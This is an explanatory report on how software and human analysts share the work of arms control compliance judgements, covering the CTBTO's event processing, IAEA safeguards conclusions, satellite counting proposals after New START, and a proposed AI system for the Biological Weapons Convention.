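# Human Judgement and Automated Analysis in Arms Control Compliance Decisions

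## What a compliance judgement is and who makes it

Arms control treaties limit or ban particular weapons, or place the materials for them under inspection. A compliance judgement is a decision by a government or an international body that a state has or has not met its obligations under such a treaty. The evidence comes from satellites, seismometers, cameras, inspectors and the states' own declarations, and there is far more of it than people could review unaided. Software has sorted much of it for decades, and governments and inspectorates increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) as well, but people still make the decision. The usual position is that software can support human judgement in that decision but cannot replace it. Whether that is right depends on what the judgement consists of.

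### From a signal to a response

An invented case shows the steps. Two neighbouring states, Calder and Merrin, belong to a treaty that bans nuclear explosions. At 3:12 one morning, seismic stations in Merrin and two other countries record a tremor under a mountain range in Calder. Software picks the signal out of background noise, estimates a magnitude of 4.1 and raises an alarm. An alarm here means any automated output that marks something as needing attention. All of this is monitoring, the collection of data on what a state is doing.

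Verification begins when somebody asks whether the data fit what Calder has promised. Merrin's analysts compare the record with past earthquakes in the same range and find that it looks more like a blast. They order satellite images from the previous month, which show a new tunnel entrance and a line of lorries leaving two days before the tremor. Merrin asks for an explanation, and Calder replies that a mining company set off a large charge. There is a mine nearby, so this is possible. Aircraft sampling the air downwind find no radioactive gas. The right kind of gas would have almost settled the matter, but a deep underground explosion may leak none.

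The analysts now write an assessment, their reasoned judgement of what happened. They put the chance that the tremor was an explosion above 95 per cent, and the chance that the explosion was nuclear at about 70 per cent. They give each figure a confidence level, which describes how strong and well tested its basis is. Confidence is high for the explosion figure because several stations recorded the tremor independently. It is low for the nuclear figure because that is based on a tunnel and some lorries.

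The assessment goes to ministers, who have to decide whether 70 per cent at low confidence is enough to declare that Calder has broken the treaty. Such a declaration is a compliance finding. How to respond is a separate decision. Ministers might protest, request inspectors, impose sanctions, withdraw Merrin from the treaty, or do very little. Even if they are sure of a breach, they may keep quiet about it, because publishing the evidence would show Calder how good Merrin's satellites are. When an assessment is doubtful, analysts often go back to collect more data.

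### Facts, inferences and findings

"A tremor of magnitude 4.1 occurred under the mountains" is a statement of technical fact. It carries a margin of error, but anyone with a seismometer in range can check it. "The tremor was an explosion" is an inference, which analysts draw from the record and from what they know about how earthquakes and blasts differ. "Calder broke the treaty" is a finding. It depends on the inference, a reading of the treaty text, evidence that Calder's own authorities were responsible, and a decision about how much doubt is tolerable when accusing a state. A better seismometer improves the first statement and perhaps the second, but it doesn't help anyone decide how much doubt to accept.

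In practice people move from one kind of statement to the next without saying so. For example, in February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, told a Washington audience that a station in Kazakhstan had measured a magnitude 2.75 explosion 720 kilometres away at Lop Nor, China's test ground. Yeaw argued that the record did not fit an earthquake or a mining blast and was what one would expect from a nuclear test. China's embassy called the charge "entirely unfounded", according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*.

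The station in Kazakhstan belongs to the network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), the Vienna body that monitors the world for nuclear tests. On 6 February the CTBTO (2026) said that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion on the day in question, and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. Eleven days after that statement, it added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). Both were far below the level at which the network can identify a test, which is an explosive yield of roughly 500 tonnes of TNT, or about 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. The CTBTO's executive secretary, Robert Floyd, concluded that nobody could confidently assess the cause from these data alone.

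Yeaw and Floyd were discussing the same station's record, though Yeaw also referred to additional data. They differed on the facts, since Yeaw described a single explosion and Floyd two events, but they differed more on what to infer. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" of anything but an explosion, while Floyd declined to infer a cause. One of the organisation's own two statements, "No event consistent with a test", sounds like a finding that no test took place. The other, "The cause cannot be assessed", leaves the question open, and is the more careful wording for an event so far below the network's threshold.

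### Who acts at each step

Who draws the inference and who makes the finding depends on the treaty. The table sets out three systems.

| Step | Nuclear safeguards | Nuclear test ban | US–Russian treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | IAEA inspectors, with seals and cameras | A global sensor network and the International Data Centre | Each side's intelligence agencies, plus inspectors where the treaty allows them |
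| Verification and assessment | IAEA Secretariat | Each member state, using the Centre's products | Each side's intelligence agencies and foreign ministry |
| Compliance finding | IAEA Board of Governors | Executive Council, once the treaty is in force | Each government, usually after talks in the treaty's commission |
| Response | The Board, the UN Security Council, individual states | Executive Council and Conference of member states, once the treaty is in force | Each government |

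Safeguards are the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to confirm that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes how inspectors check a state's declarations against their own samples and measurements, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

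The inspectors' results go to the Secretariat, the agency's permanent staff. As the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* explains, the Secretariat evaluates all the relevant information it holds about a state, follows up anomalies and inconsistencies, and draws a conclusion, which it reports to the Board of Governors each year. The broadest conclusion it can draw is that *all* nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. To draw it, the Secretariat must have completed its evaluations and found no sign of diversion or undeclared work. The state must also have accepted an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the agency more information and wider access. If the evaluations are still running, or the state has no Additional Protocol, the conclusion covers only *declared* material. The Secretariat draws no conclusion for a state with no safeguards agreement.

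Each of these conclusions rests on not having found something, so it is only as reliable as the search behind it. If a real breach raises no alarm, which is called a miss, the clean conclusion stands. The Secretariat's international civil servants write the assessment. When they find a problem they cannot resolve, the matter goes to the Board, where 35 governments decide, by vote if necessary, whether the state is in non-compliance.

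Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1996, technical staff analyse monitoring data and leave the final judgement about any event to the member states. The treaty provides for 337 monitoring facilities. Some record shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air, and others sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases. Their data go to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Part I, paragraph 18 of the Protocol, printed in CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), requires the Centre to routinely apply "automatic processing methods and interactive human analysis" to the raw data. The Centre must supply the resulting products to every member state free of charge. These products do not settle what an event was, since the final decision on that "shall remain the responsibility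 of States Parties".

Paragraph 18 therefore gives people a role at two points, for different reasons. The Centre's analysts work on the signals because the drafters did not leave these to software. Governments alone then judge what an event was. The Centre may screen out events that look natural or like ordinary man-made blasts, and it must give a number showing how far each event meets the screening criteria. Paragraph 18 does not let it label the remaining events as nuclear.

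Under the Protocol, a member state can ask the Centre to apply the state's own screening criteria to the data, install the state's own algorithms on the Centre's computers, or carry out an expert analysis of a particular event. In each case the output counts as the product of the requesting state, even though computers and staff in Vienna generated it.

A state that suspects a test could then ask the suspected state for clarification, which is due within 48 hours, or request an on-site inspection. The Executive Council, made up of 51 member states, would have 96 hours to decide on the inspection and would need 30 votes to approve it. A team of at most 40 people, none of them nationals of the requesting or the inspected state, would search an area of no more than 1,000 square kilometres. The team would report its factual findings, and inspectors who disagreed could attach their own observations.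 The Council would review the report and address whether a breach had occurred.

None of these later procedures is available, because the treaty is not in force. Forty-four named states with nuclear technology must ratify it first, and nine have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The CTBTO (2026) counted 188 signatures and 179 ratifications in July. The monitoring system is already operating, with more than 90 per cent of its facilities running. It has detected all of North Korea's declared tests, and every signatory receives the location, time, depth and magnitude of a suspected explosion within hours. Governments can use this information to make their own assessments, but no Council exists to send inspectors to Lop Nor. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Chinese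 and US officials have instead discussed the allegation quietly during 2026 on the sidelines of other meetings.

The treaties between Washington and Moscow had no international staff to check compliance. Each side gathered its own evidence, chiefly through satellites and other forms of intelligence collection, which the treaties call national technical means. The first agreements, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and SALT I of 1972, relied on these alone. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 added on-site inspections, and START I, signed in 1991, had a 74-page inspection protocol. Each side's intelligence agencies assessed the other's conduct. Its foreign ministry then compared that assessment with the treaty text and took any doubts to a joint commission that the treaty had set up for compliance questions.

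Such a commission can clear up a misunderstanding, but with two parties and no neutral member it cannot rule against either, so each government is in effect both accuser and judge. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019 after each side had accused the other of breaking it and the commission had failed to resolve the charges. Mayhew and colleagues, who have sat in such negotiations, conclude from this that governments should raise concerns early and in confidence, because they tend to become fixed in their positions once an accusation is public. The advice is sensible, but it helps less where one side denies the facts, since neither party has any more reason to give way in private.

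### Arms control in late 2026

The last treaty of this bilateral kind, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. Signed in 2010 and extended for five years in 2021, it limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections had stopped in 2020 with the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, and President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reported that Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same. President Trump ignored the offer and wanted a new treaty to include China, whose arsenal had grown from 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020, but Beijing refused.

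Nothing has replaced New START. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association notes that their joint statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals. The only hint of movement was that Xi Jinping, in a statement released before the meeting, left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts.

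American satellites still pass over Russian missile fields, and Russian satellites over American ones, so monitoring goes on much as it did before New START expired. But verification means comparing conduct with an obligation, and no obligation now limits the size of the two largest arsenals. An analyst in Washington can still estimate how many warheads Russia has deployed, but no total would now breach the treaty.

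### What a wrong judgement costs

Where obligations remain, a finding against a state can lead to sanctions, which the test-ban treaty lists in the title of Article V among the means of ensuring compliance. It can end a treaty, as the accusations over the INF Treaty did. It can also help to start a war, as in 2003, when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq after their governments judged that it was hiding active weapons programmes, which turned out not to exist.

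A judgement that wrongly clears a state leaves it free to go on building a banned weapon. Before the 1991 Gulf War, for example, Iraq was secretly working to enrich uranium for a bomb while IAEA inspectors regularly confirmed that its declared nuclear material was in order.

A false accusation is denied at once, and the accused state may also question the accuser's motives, as China did in February 2026 when its embassy called the Lop Nor charge an excuse for the United States to resume testing. A missed programme draws no complaint, sometimes for years. The drafters of the test-ban treaty allowed for both errors. After an on-site inspection, the Executive Council would have to address whether the inspected state had broken the treaty and whether the other state had abused its right to request the inspection.

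## Dividing the work between software and analysts

Under the test-ban treaty, software and analysts in Vienna process the signals, and governments judge what each event was. The drafters set that division in 1996, and software can do much more now. An inspectorate or ministry that wants to use today's software has to decide, for each task, how much to automate and what its analysts must still do.

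### Degrees of automation

People and software can share a task in many ways between fully manual and fully automated work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) uses a ten-level scale that Sheridan and a colleague first drew up in the 1970s. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the people who work with it. The levels describe how a person and a computer share the choice of an action, so they fit the work of an inspectorate only roughly.

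| What the software does | Level | Arms control example |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts: sets out all the options | 2 | Files every satellite image of a missile base by date and place |
| Flags: narrows the options to a few | 3 | Marks the minutes of camera footage in which a fuel cask moved |
| Ranks: puts the likeliest first | 3 | Lists a week's alarms with the most unusual at the top |
| Recommends: suggests one answer | 4 | Labels a tremor "probably an earthquake" |
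| Acts once a person approves | 5 | Prepares an order for a sharper satellite image and sends it when the analyst agrees |
| Acts unless stopped | 6 | Sends the order after ten minutes unless the analyst cancels it |
| Acts alone | 7–10 | Sends the order itself, and tells the analyst afterwards (7), if asked (8), if it sees fit (9) or not at all (10) |

Ranking alarms removes none of them from the list, but an analyst who has time to review only twenty never sees the twenty-first, so in practice ranking works much like flagging.

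In a "human in the loop" arrangement, a machine's result has no effect until a person has examined and accepted it. Level 5 and all lower levels meet this definition. Level 6 can look the same when there are few alarms, but if one analyst faces 300 alarms in a night, a level 6 system will send out orders the analyst has not examined, whereas a level 5 system would hold them for review.

Parasuraman and colleagues also divided work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation, so calling a whole system "automated" is not very informative without naming the stage. The test-ban system gathers data almost without human help, shares the analysis between software and staff, and leaves the judgement to governments, which may make it without software.

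In choosing a level of automation, the three researchers first considered how it would affect people's workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and skills. They then considered how reliable the software was and how much harm a wrong action could do. This order makes sense for inspectorates, because a reviewer who used to watch all the footage from a plant and now watches only the clips that software has marked may slowly forget what an ordinary day there looks like.

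The scale is better for describing a system than for predicting how people will behave in it. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, accept another researcher's criticism that such models may not match what operators do in complex systems. A level on the scale also doesn't show what the person in the loop knows. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, imagines a fully automated chain that begins with sensor data and ends with a confident recommendation to a national leader. The leader makes the decision but has only the information the system provides. Lin was writing about the launch of nuclear weapons, but a minister who receives an automated assessment of a possible treaty breach would be in much the same position.

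### A test for each task

Lin lists conditions that make AI less risky in organisations that handle nuclear weapons, and the case for an application gets stronger as it meets more of them. Mistakes should have minor consequences, people should have time to review the output and a clear correct answer to compare it with, and the organisation should be able to carry on if the AI fails. Lin also favours applications similar to ones companies already use, and those where somebody can prevent the worst results of a failure.

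In arms control, the monitored state may also want to deceive the system, and the right answer may depend on how one reads a treaty. Neither difficulty arises when, say, software predicts which missile part will wear out. Adding them to the most useful of Lin's conditions gives five questions to ask about any task.

How to divide the work depends partly on whether anyone can check the output against known answers. An analyst can check a count of bombers against a sharper picture of the same airfield, but nobody can check an estimate of a government's intentions until its archives open, if they ever do. Lin therefore regards judgements of intent as badly suited to AI.

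Few past cases are suitable for measuring how often a program misses a nuclear test. North Korea has declared six tests. A program that missed 39 per cent of tests would still correctly label all six as explosions about one time in twenty, because 0.61 multiplied by itself six times is roughly 0.05. A perfect record on those six therefore rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only miss rates higher than 39 per cent. Showing in the same way that a program misses fewer than 1 per cent of tests would take about 300 known tests without a miss. The world has seen some 2,000 nuclear tests, but most took place at a handful of sites before the present monitoring network existed.

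How to divide the work depends partly on whether people can correct a mistake before it does harm. A reviewer loses a minute when software flags a harmless clip of footage, but nobody looks again at a clip in which it missed a real diversion. Sokolov (2021), in *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification*, therefore called for camera software whose training penalises misses. This leads to more false alarms, but a reviewer can dismiss them.

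Governments can adapt to the software that monitors them, whereas earthquakes do not change when seismologists improve a program. A state that learns how software recognises its aircraft can build dummies with the same outline, and an error rate measured on last year's pictures of real aircraft will then be wrong.

Some compliance decisions depend on what a treaty means, and negotiators sometimes settle that in advance. In *Inspections without Inspectors*, Morić and Korda (2025) point out that New START counted every operational heavy bomber as carrying one nuclear warhead, although in peacetime the bombers carried none. The rule was inaccurate, but it meant that the bombers only had to be counted, without anyone determining what was on board. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no such rule. Guthrie (2025) explains that it allows materials and technologies for peaceful purposes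 and bans them for others, so the same fermenter may be lawful or unlawful depending on why somebody bought it.

The table applies the five questions to six tasks.

| Task | Known answers? | Enough past cases? | Correctable in time? | Will the state adapt? | Treaty meaning? | Reasonable share for software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting bombers | Yes, from sharper images | Yes | Yes, on the next pass | Yes: dummies, hangars | No, if the text has a counting rule | Counts alone; people check samples and mismatches |
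| Reviewing camera footage | Yes, a person can watch it | Many routine days, very few diversions | False alarms yes, misses often not | Yes: blocked views, staged routine | Rarely | Flags; people also watch a sample of the rest |
| Sorting news reports | Partly; readers disagree about relevance | Yes | Yes, if the rest stay searchable | Yes: planted stories | Rarely | Sorts and ranks |
| Estimating an explosion's yield | Only where a state has published yields | Few for most sites | Yes, before any finding | Perhaps, by muffling the blast | Only if the treaty sets a yield limit | Recommends a figure with its margin of error |
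| Inferring intent | Seldom, and decades later | No | Doubtful | Yes, by hiding it | Often | Finds and sorts evidence |
| Declaring a breach | No agreed answer | No | No, once it is public | Yes | Yes | None in the decision |

Software counts bombers well, even though the monitored state has strong reason to cheat, because a person can settle a doubtful case with a better picture. Camera review looks like similar work, and error rates in systems already in use show that software can do much of it. But inspectorates have hardly any footage of real diversions. Sokolov's working group expected developers to draw their examples from similar plants and computer simulations. That is a reason to have people watch some of the footage the software did not flag.

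The main problem with news reports is their volume, and an error does little harm as long as the discarded reports remain available. Deception is harder to deal with. Vogel warns in *AI and bio threat assessments* that people can exploit the weaknesses of AI systems to generate flawed information, and a ranking program that favors frequently repeated stories will push a widely copied false one up the list.

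Software is good at the arithmetic of calculating an explosion's yield from its seismic magnitude, but the same yield produces different magnitudes at different depths and in hard rock or loose ground. At a site where nobody has published yields, an analyst has to estimate those conditions, and the calculated yield may depend more on that estimate than on the seismic record.

Vogel doubts that AI can do much to infer a motive for building biological weapons. AI systems work with recorded data, but past weapons programmes depended heavily on practical skill that people never wrote down. Human analysts reading the same files would miss it too. An inspector who can interview a laboratory's former staff has a better chance of learning about it, so this is a stronger argument for interviews than for human analysis in general. It is also hard to measure how often people are right about intent,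 but they can at least explain their reasons to a critic and answer questions about them.

### Where the IAEA has drawn the line

Sokolov's working group met under the IAEA in October 2021 and looked at using AI to review camera footage and to check spent reactor fuel. For the fuel checks, programs interpret gamma-ray measurements and images of Cerenkov light, the faint blue glow that the fuel gives off under water. Developers can train and test these programs on simulated fuel because the physics is well understood. The programs were sometimes as accurate as traditional instruments, but the group did not think they were accurate enough to make decisions autonomously. It expected AI to become a useful aid to inspectors but not to replace them.

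In January 2025 the IAEA brought 30 outside experts to Vienna for a three-day workshop, and published the results in *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025). AI was already helping the agency's staff find relevant material in open sources and review surveillance footage, but the report states that AI cannot replace its analysts and inspectors "nor recommend safeguards conclusions".

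This is stricter than a rule that keeps a human in the loop. Such a rule would let software propose a conclusion about a state for an official to accept or reject, because the official would still decide. The workshop's limit excludes that too. For conclusions, it keeps software at level 3 or below, where it can sort and flag evidence but cannot suggest a conclusion. The participants' views do not bind the agency, which planned to draw on them for its internal policies.

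Some of the participants' reasons rest on what AI could do in early 2025. They said that AI "does not reason but generates patterns from data" and cannot tell correlation from causation. They also said that language models, the AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions and draft, currently cannot avoid hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. The claim about reasoning is now out of date, since current models can work through long technical arguments to results that people can check, but models still make things up. How often they do so varies with the model and the task, so a figure from early 2025 is of little use in judging a system that an inspectorate might buy today.

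If AI reasoned as well as a good analyst, the case against replacing analysts would be much weaker, because it was largely about the quality of the output. Part of it would survive, since there would still be too few confirmed diversions to measure how many the AI would miss. The case against letting software recommend conclusions would hardly change, because better reasoning would not settle the participants' concerns. They wanted AI to fit the agency's legal mandate, keep the trust of member states and meet the agency's information security requirements, and they wanted people to remain in control of the findings.

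A capable model could still be useful as a second opinion, but an analyst who sees its answer first may stop looking for reasons to doubt it. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. An inspectorate could reduce the risk by having the analyst write a conclusion before seeing the model's, but the workshop's current rule would forbid even this.

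### Counting weapons from orbit

Two proposals from the autumn of 2025 would have given software a larger role in verification. Morić, a physicist at Princeton, and Korda, of the Federation of American Scientists, published one in November, three months before New START was due to expire. Russia did not want inspectors back on its bases, so Morić and Korda proposed an interim agreement that would keep the treaty's limits, restore its data exchanges, and use satellites in place of inspections.

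Earlier treaties barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites. Under this plan, which Morić and Korda call "cooperative technical means", each side would help the other's satellites observe its weapons. The inspecting side would choose a missile silo or a submarine in port and name a time, and the host would open the doors as a satellite passed over. To show how many warheads a missile carried, the host would uncover the missile's front section so that analysts could count the re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they fall through the atmosphere.

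Software would do most of the monitoring at air bases. Radar satellites can take images at night and through cloud, and an AI program would find the aircraft in those images, identify their types and count the nuclear bombers. When the sky cleared, the system would direct an optical satellite, which takes sharper images, to the base. Remote inspectors would then read a code painted on each bomber and check that the bomber was where its owner had declared.

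Weapons stores need a different technique. Two radar images of the same ground, taken on different days, match closely if nothing has moved. Where vehicles have driven across the ground, the images no longer match, so the tracks show up even if no satellite imaged the vehicles. A program would compare successive images and alert an inspector to anything unusual. Morić and Korda suggest covering the access roads with compacted sand, or laying chains across them, to make the traces clearer.

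The program would direct satellites on its own, at automation level 7 or higher, but a mistake in that task would waste only a picture. People would choose what to inspect and read the codes. They would also decide what an alert meant, such as whether a crane beside a silo was there for maintenance, as the host said, or to load another missile. A joint body like New START's commission would take up disputes, and each government would still reach its own finding.

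Morić and Korda describe several limits of satellite monitoring. A satellite cannot tell a real warhead from a decoy, so counting re-entry vehicles gives only the maximum number of warheads. The fin that distinguishes a nuclear-capable B-52 bomber from a conventional one is about 30 centimetres long, the width of a single pixel in good commercial images. Commercial satellites may not be able to show whether an open silo holds a missile, and the inspected country could put an inflatable dummy inside. Loading one large Russian missile took about 12 hours, by an American estimate from 2000, so satellites would have to pass over more often than every 12 hours to be sure of catching it.

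Supporters of remote monitoring cite a US government assessment of January 2025 as evidence that it can work. The assessment found, with high confidence, that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above New START's limits, although Russia had suspended its participation almost two years before. This is good evidence about large violations but weaker evidence for a system that would run for many years without inspectors, because the American analysts could still draw on what they had learned from inspections until 2020 and data exchanges until 2023, and on intelligence other than satellite images.

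The plan requires limits to check and a cooperative partner, and it has had neither since New START expired. The United States and Russia can still use software to analyze images of each other's airfields, but neither has to paint codes on its bombers or open a silo on request.

### An AI system for the biological weapons ban

The other proposal came from the US government. On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention, and promised "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The convention has been in force since 1975 and has no inspectorate. Its members negotiated for years over a verification protocol, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States refused to support the text. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed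 the announcement. Russia called the idea "brilliant" (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*).

Biology is hard to verify for reasons that have little to do with computing power. Nuclear inspectors can compare the material entering a plant with the material leaving it, but Guthrie notes that this works badly for living organisms, which multiply and die. Fluegel adds that the equipment and processes used to make a medicine can also make a weapon, and that some specialists now think true verification is impossible. All five questions have unfavourable answers for biology. Known weapons programmes are few, a state running one would disguise it as research, and whether the work is illegal depends on its purpose.

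The United States never explained how its system would work. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a sceptical account by a long-standing observer of the convention, reports that the United States submitted no working paper to the convention's meetings that December and instead held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. The first question on the event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), was "What exactly is AI?" In a speech, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help states fill in their annual reports under the convention, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He turned to verification in the last paragraph and did not connect it with AI.

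Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* proposes a one-year voluntary trial. Software would compare the annual reports with public records such as scientific papers, patents and purchasing notices. It would flag oddities, such as a laboratory that suddenly stops publishing, and a human analyst would review each one. A state that still had concerns could then ask for consultations, which Article V of the convention already provides for. This design stays at level 3 because the software only produces leads and does not judge compliance.

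Even this modest version has a problem with its data. Of the 113 states that had submitted reports when the convention's support staff counted them in 2025, 74 had restricted access to theirs. A program that could read only public reports would therefore examine just the 39 states that had chosen to be open, and would raise most of its alarms about them. Other governments would learn that publishing invites suspicion. Guthrie also records that participants in the 2025 meetings discussed the reports as a way to build trust, not as something designed for assessing compliance. States might fill them in more guardedly if they knew that a program was checking them for inconsistencies.

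More than a year after the speech, the United States has still not presented a design for the proposed system in the convention's talks. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Guthrie's daily account of the August negotiations, does not mention the system. AI did come up as a danger when the chair opened the session by citing reports that people had used it to design viruses unknown in nature. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, also counts AI among the threats that the convention must now cover.

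The working group's draft report would set up a further group to examine compliance and verification, and that group could take up a trial like the Georgetown one. By the end of August delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on about 93 per cent of the draft's wording, but any part could still be dropped if they fail to agree on the whole. The United States was among the delegations that objected in August, and it questioned a reference to verification measures that might be legally binding. The last session is due to open on 7 December 2026, and a review conference will consider the result in 2027.

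## Running automated detection with analyst review

The International Data Centre in Vienna has an operating record that goes back to 1999, unlike the plans to count bombers from orbit and to check biological weapons reports with software. Every day, the Centre's software turns the test-ban network's recordings into lists of events, and its analysts correct the lists. The Centre keeps both versions, so its staff can count the software's errors and, with more difficulty, the analysts' errors.

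### From a tremor to a bulletin

The software first processes each station's data separately. At a seismic station, it compares the strength of the ground motion over the last few seconds with the average over a longer period, and records a detection when the ratio passes a set threshold. It then measures the wave's arrival time, its strength and the direction it came from, and labels the wave by the path it seems to have taken through the Earth.

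A detection at one station might be only local noise, so a second program, Global Association, looks for detections at several stations that a single event could have caused. It divides the Earth's surface into a grid, works out when waves from each point would have reached each station, and forms an event where enough detections fit.

Global Association runs three times as data arrive, producing a list of events each time. The first list appears about an hour after the recordings and uses data from the primary seismic stations and the underwater sound stations. Software then requests recordings of the listed events from auxiliary seismic stations. The second list, after about four hours, adds these recordings and infrasound, the very low-frequency sound that travels slowly through the air. The third list, at about six hours, adds data that arrived late.

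Analysts start from the third list and go through it event by event, discarding those that did not happen and correcting the rest, as Qorbani, Wang and colleagues describe in *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*. The analysts next look for events the software missed, first with scanning programs and then by searching the recordings directly. Two rounds of checking follow.

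The review produces two lists. The fuller one, the Late Event Bulletin, includes events recorded by at least three seismic stations, two infrasound stations or two underwater stations. The narrower Reviewed Event Bulletin, the Centre's standard product for governments, requires recordings from three primary stations and a minimum score for the quality of their measurements. Between June 1999 and May 2023, the third automatic lists contained 1.27 million events, the Late Event Bulletin 945,000 and the Reviewed Event Bulletin 760,000.

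Most of the real events are earthquakes. At this stage an analyst decides only whether something happened, where, and how large it was.

### What the analysts change

Analysts reject a large share of the events the software detects. Tibi, Encarnacao and colleagues (2019), in *The Iterative Processing Framework*, put the share at about 43 per cent in an average year. Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, found more than 58 per cent for October 2013 to November 2023, but they studied the first list, which the software makes with the least data. They also counted an event as real only if it matched one on the fuller reviewed list within 5 degrees and 60 seconds and shared detections at two stations, so an event that analysts kept but moved a long way would count as false.

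Many false events arise because the network's stations are far apart. The software sometimes combines detections of small, unrelated tremors in different parts of the world into one event that never occurred. Alamneh, Qorbani Chegeni and Rambolamanana (2025) found that analysts reject other events because fewer than three seismic stations remain after they correct the detections.

Analysts also add events. Wang, Bittner and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis and Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts*, counted these in two ways. An event keeps its identification number however much an analyst alters it, so they first compared the numbers on the third automatic list with those on the fuller reviewed list. They found 167,966 events that analysts had added between January 2010 and November 2022, about 36 a day and 27 per cent of the reviewed list. They then ran a program called BulCMP,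 which ignores the numbers and matches events by time, place and magnitude. It found no counterpart on the automatic list for 36 per cent of reviewed events.

Wang and colleagues do not explain the gap, but it may arise because the first method matches events by number and BulCMP matches them by location. Suppose the software puts a tremor in the wrong ocean, and an analyst replaces half of its detections and then moves it 2,000 kilometres. The event keeps its number, so the first method credits it to the software. BulCMP finds nothing near the new location and counts the event as an addition. The first method can also overcount additions, because an event that an analyst discards and rebuilds from the same detections gets a new number. The 27 per cent is the better guide to how many events analysts had to build themselves. The 36 per cent is closer to the share of events that a government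 would miss or put in the wrong place if it relied on the automatic list.

Most of the additions are small, with magnitudes around 3.5, but the software sometimes loses a larger event. Wang and colleagues traced a magnitude 4.4 event off the coast of Chile that eight seismic stations had detected. The software formed an event from some of those detections in the first list, but it was missing from the second and third lists, and an analyst had to rebuild it. The software had named the wave correctly at only one of the eight stations. A wrong name means a wrong predicted arrival time, so good detections can look as if they do not come from the same event. At the La Paz station, the software had correctly named just 7 per cent of the waves of one common type from earlier events in the same area.

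Analysts spend much of their day on corrections of this kind. *Assessment of the impact of interactive analysis on Primary Array Seismic stations*, by Alamneh, Qorbani and colleagues, covers stations with a group of instruments on one site. In 2023, analysts renamed about a third of these stations' detections, moved the arrival times of a quarter by more than two seconds, and added some 74,000 detections by hand.

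The analysts make mistakes as well. In September 2024 the Centre tested its Reviewed Event Bulletin for three days against a second list, which staff produced independently several weeks later. Saragiotis, Fernando and colleagues, in *A comparison of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletins with a baseline*, report that the bulletin contained 61 of the 63 events of magnitude 4 or more on the second list, or 96.8 per cent, one event short of the 98 per cent target. At magnitude 3.5 and above it contained 156 of 169, or 92.3 per cent. An explosion of magnitude 3.5 could have a yield of around 100 tonnes if the state set it off in hard rock and did nothing to conceal it. The second list may also contain errors, so a mismatch does not establish which of the two is wrong.

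Neither list includes every seismic event. For the first two weeks of May 2010, a Sandia analyst with more than 30 years' experience compiled every event that the network's recordings would support, including some that only one station had recorded. Tibi and colleagues used the resulting list of 11,378 events as their benchmark. The Centre's fuller reviewed list lacked 9,802 of them. Few of these were oversights, since the Centre's rules exclude events that only one or two seismic stations recorded. The Centre also lacks the staff to review them all. Qorbani and colleagues estimate that at least a fifth of the present workload exceeds the unit's capacity, which often means bringing in two outside helpers. The Centre now aims to issue the bulletin within ten days, but it will have only two days once the treaty is in force.

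### A program that uses the silent stations

Global Association uses only the stations that recorded a signal, but analysts also check the ones that did not. If a sensitive station close to a supposed event recorded no signal, the event probably did not happen.

NET-VISA, a machine-learning program that the CTBTO began developing with outside computer scientists in 2009, calculates the probability that each station would detect a possible event and how the signals' arrival times and strengths would be likely to vary. It learns most of these probabilities from lists that analysts have corrected. It searches for the set of events that best explains the whole pattern of detections and non-detections. It scores each event by comparing how probable its detections would be if the event were real with how probable they would be if they were noise or echoes.

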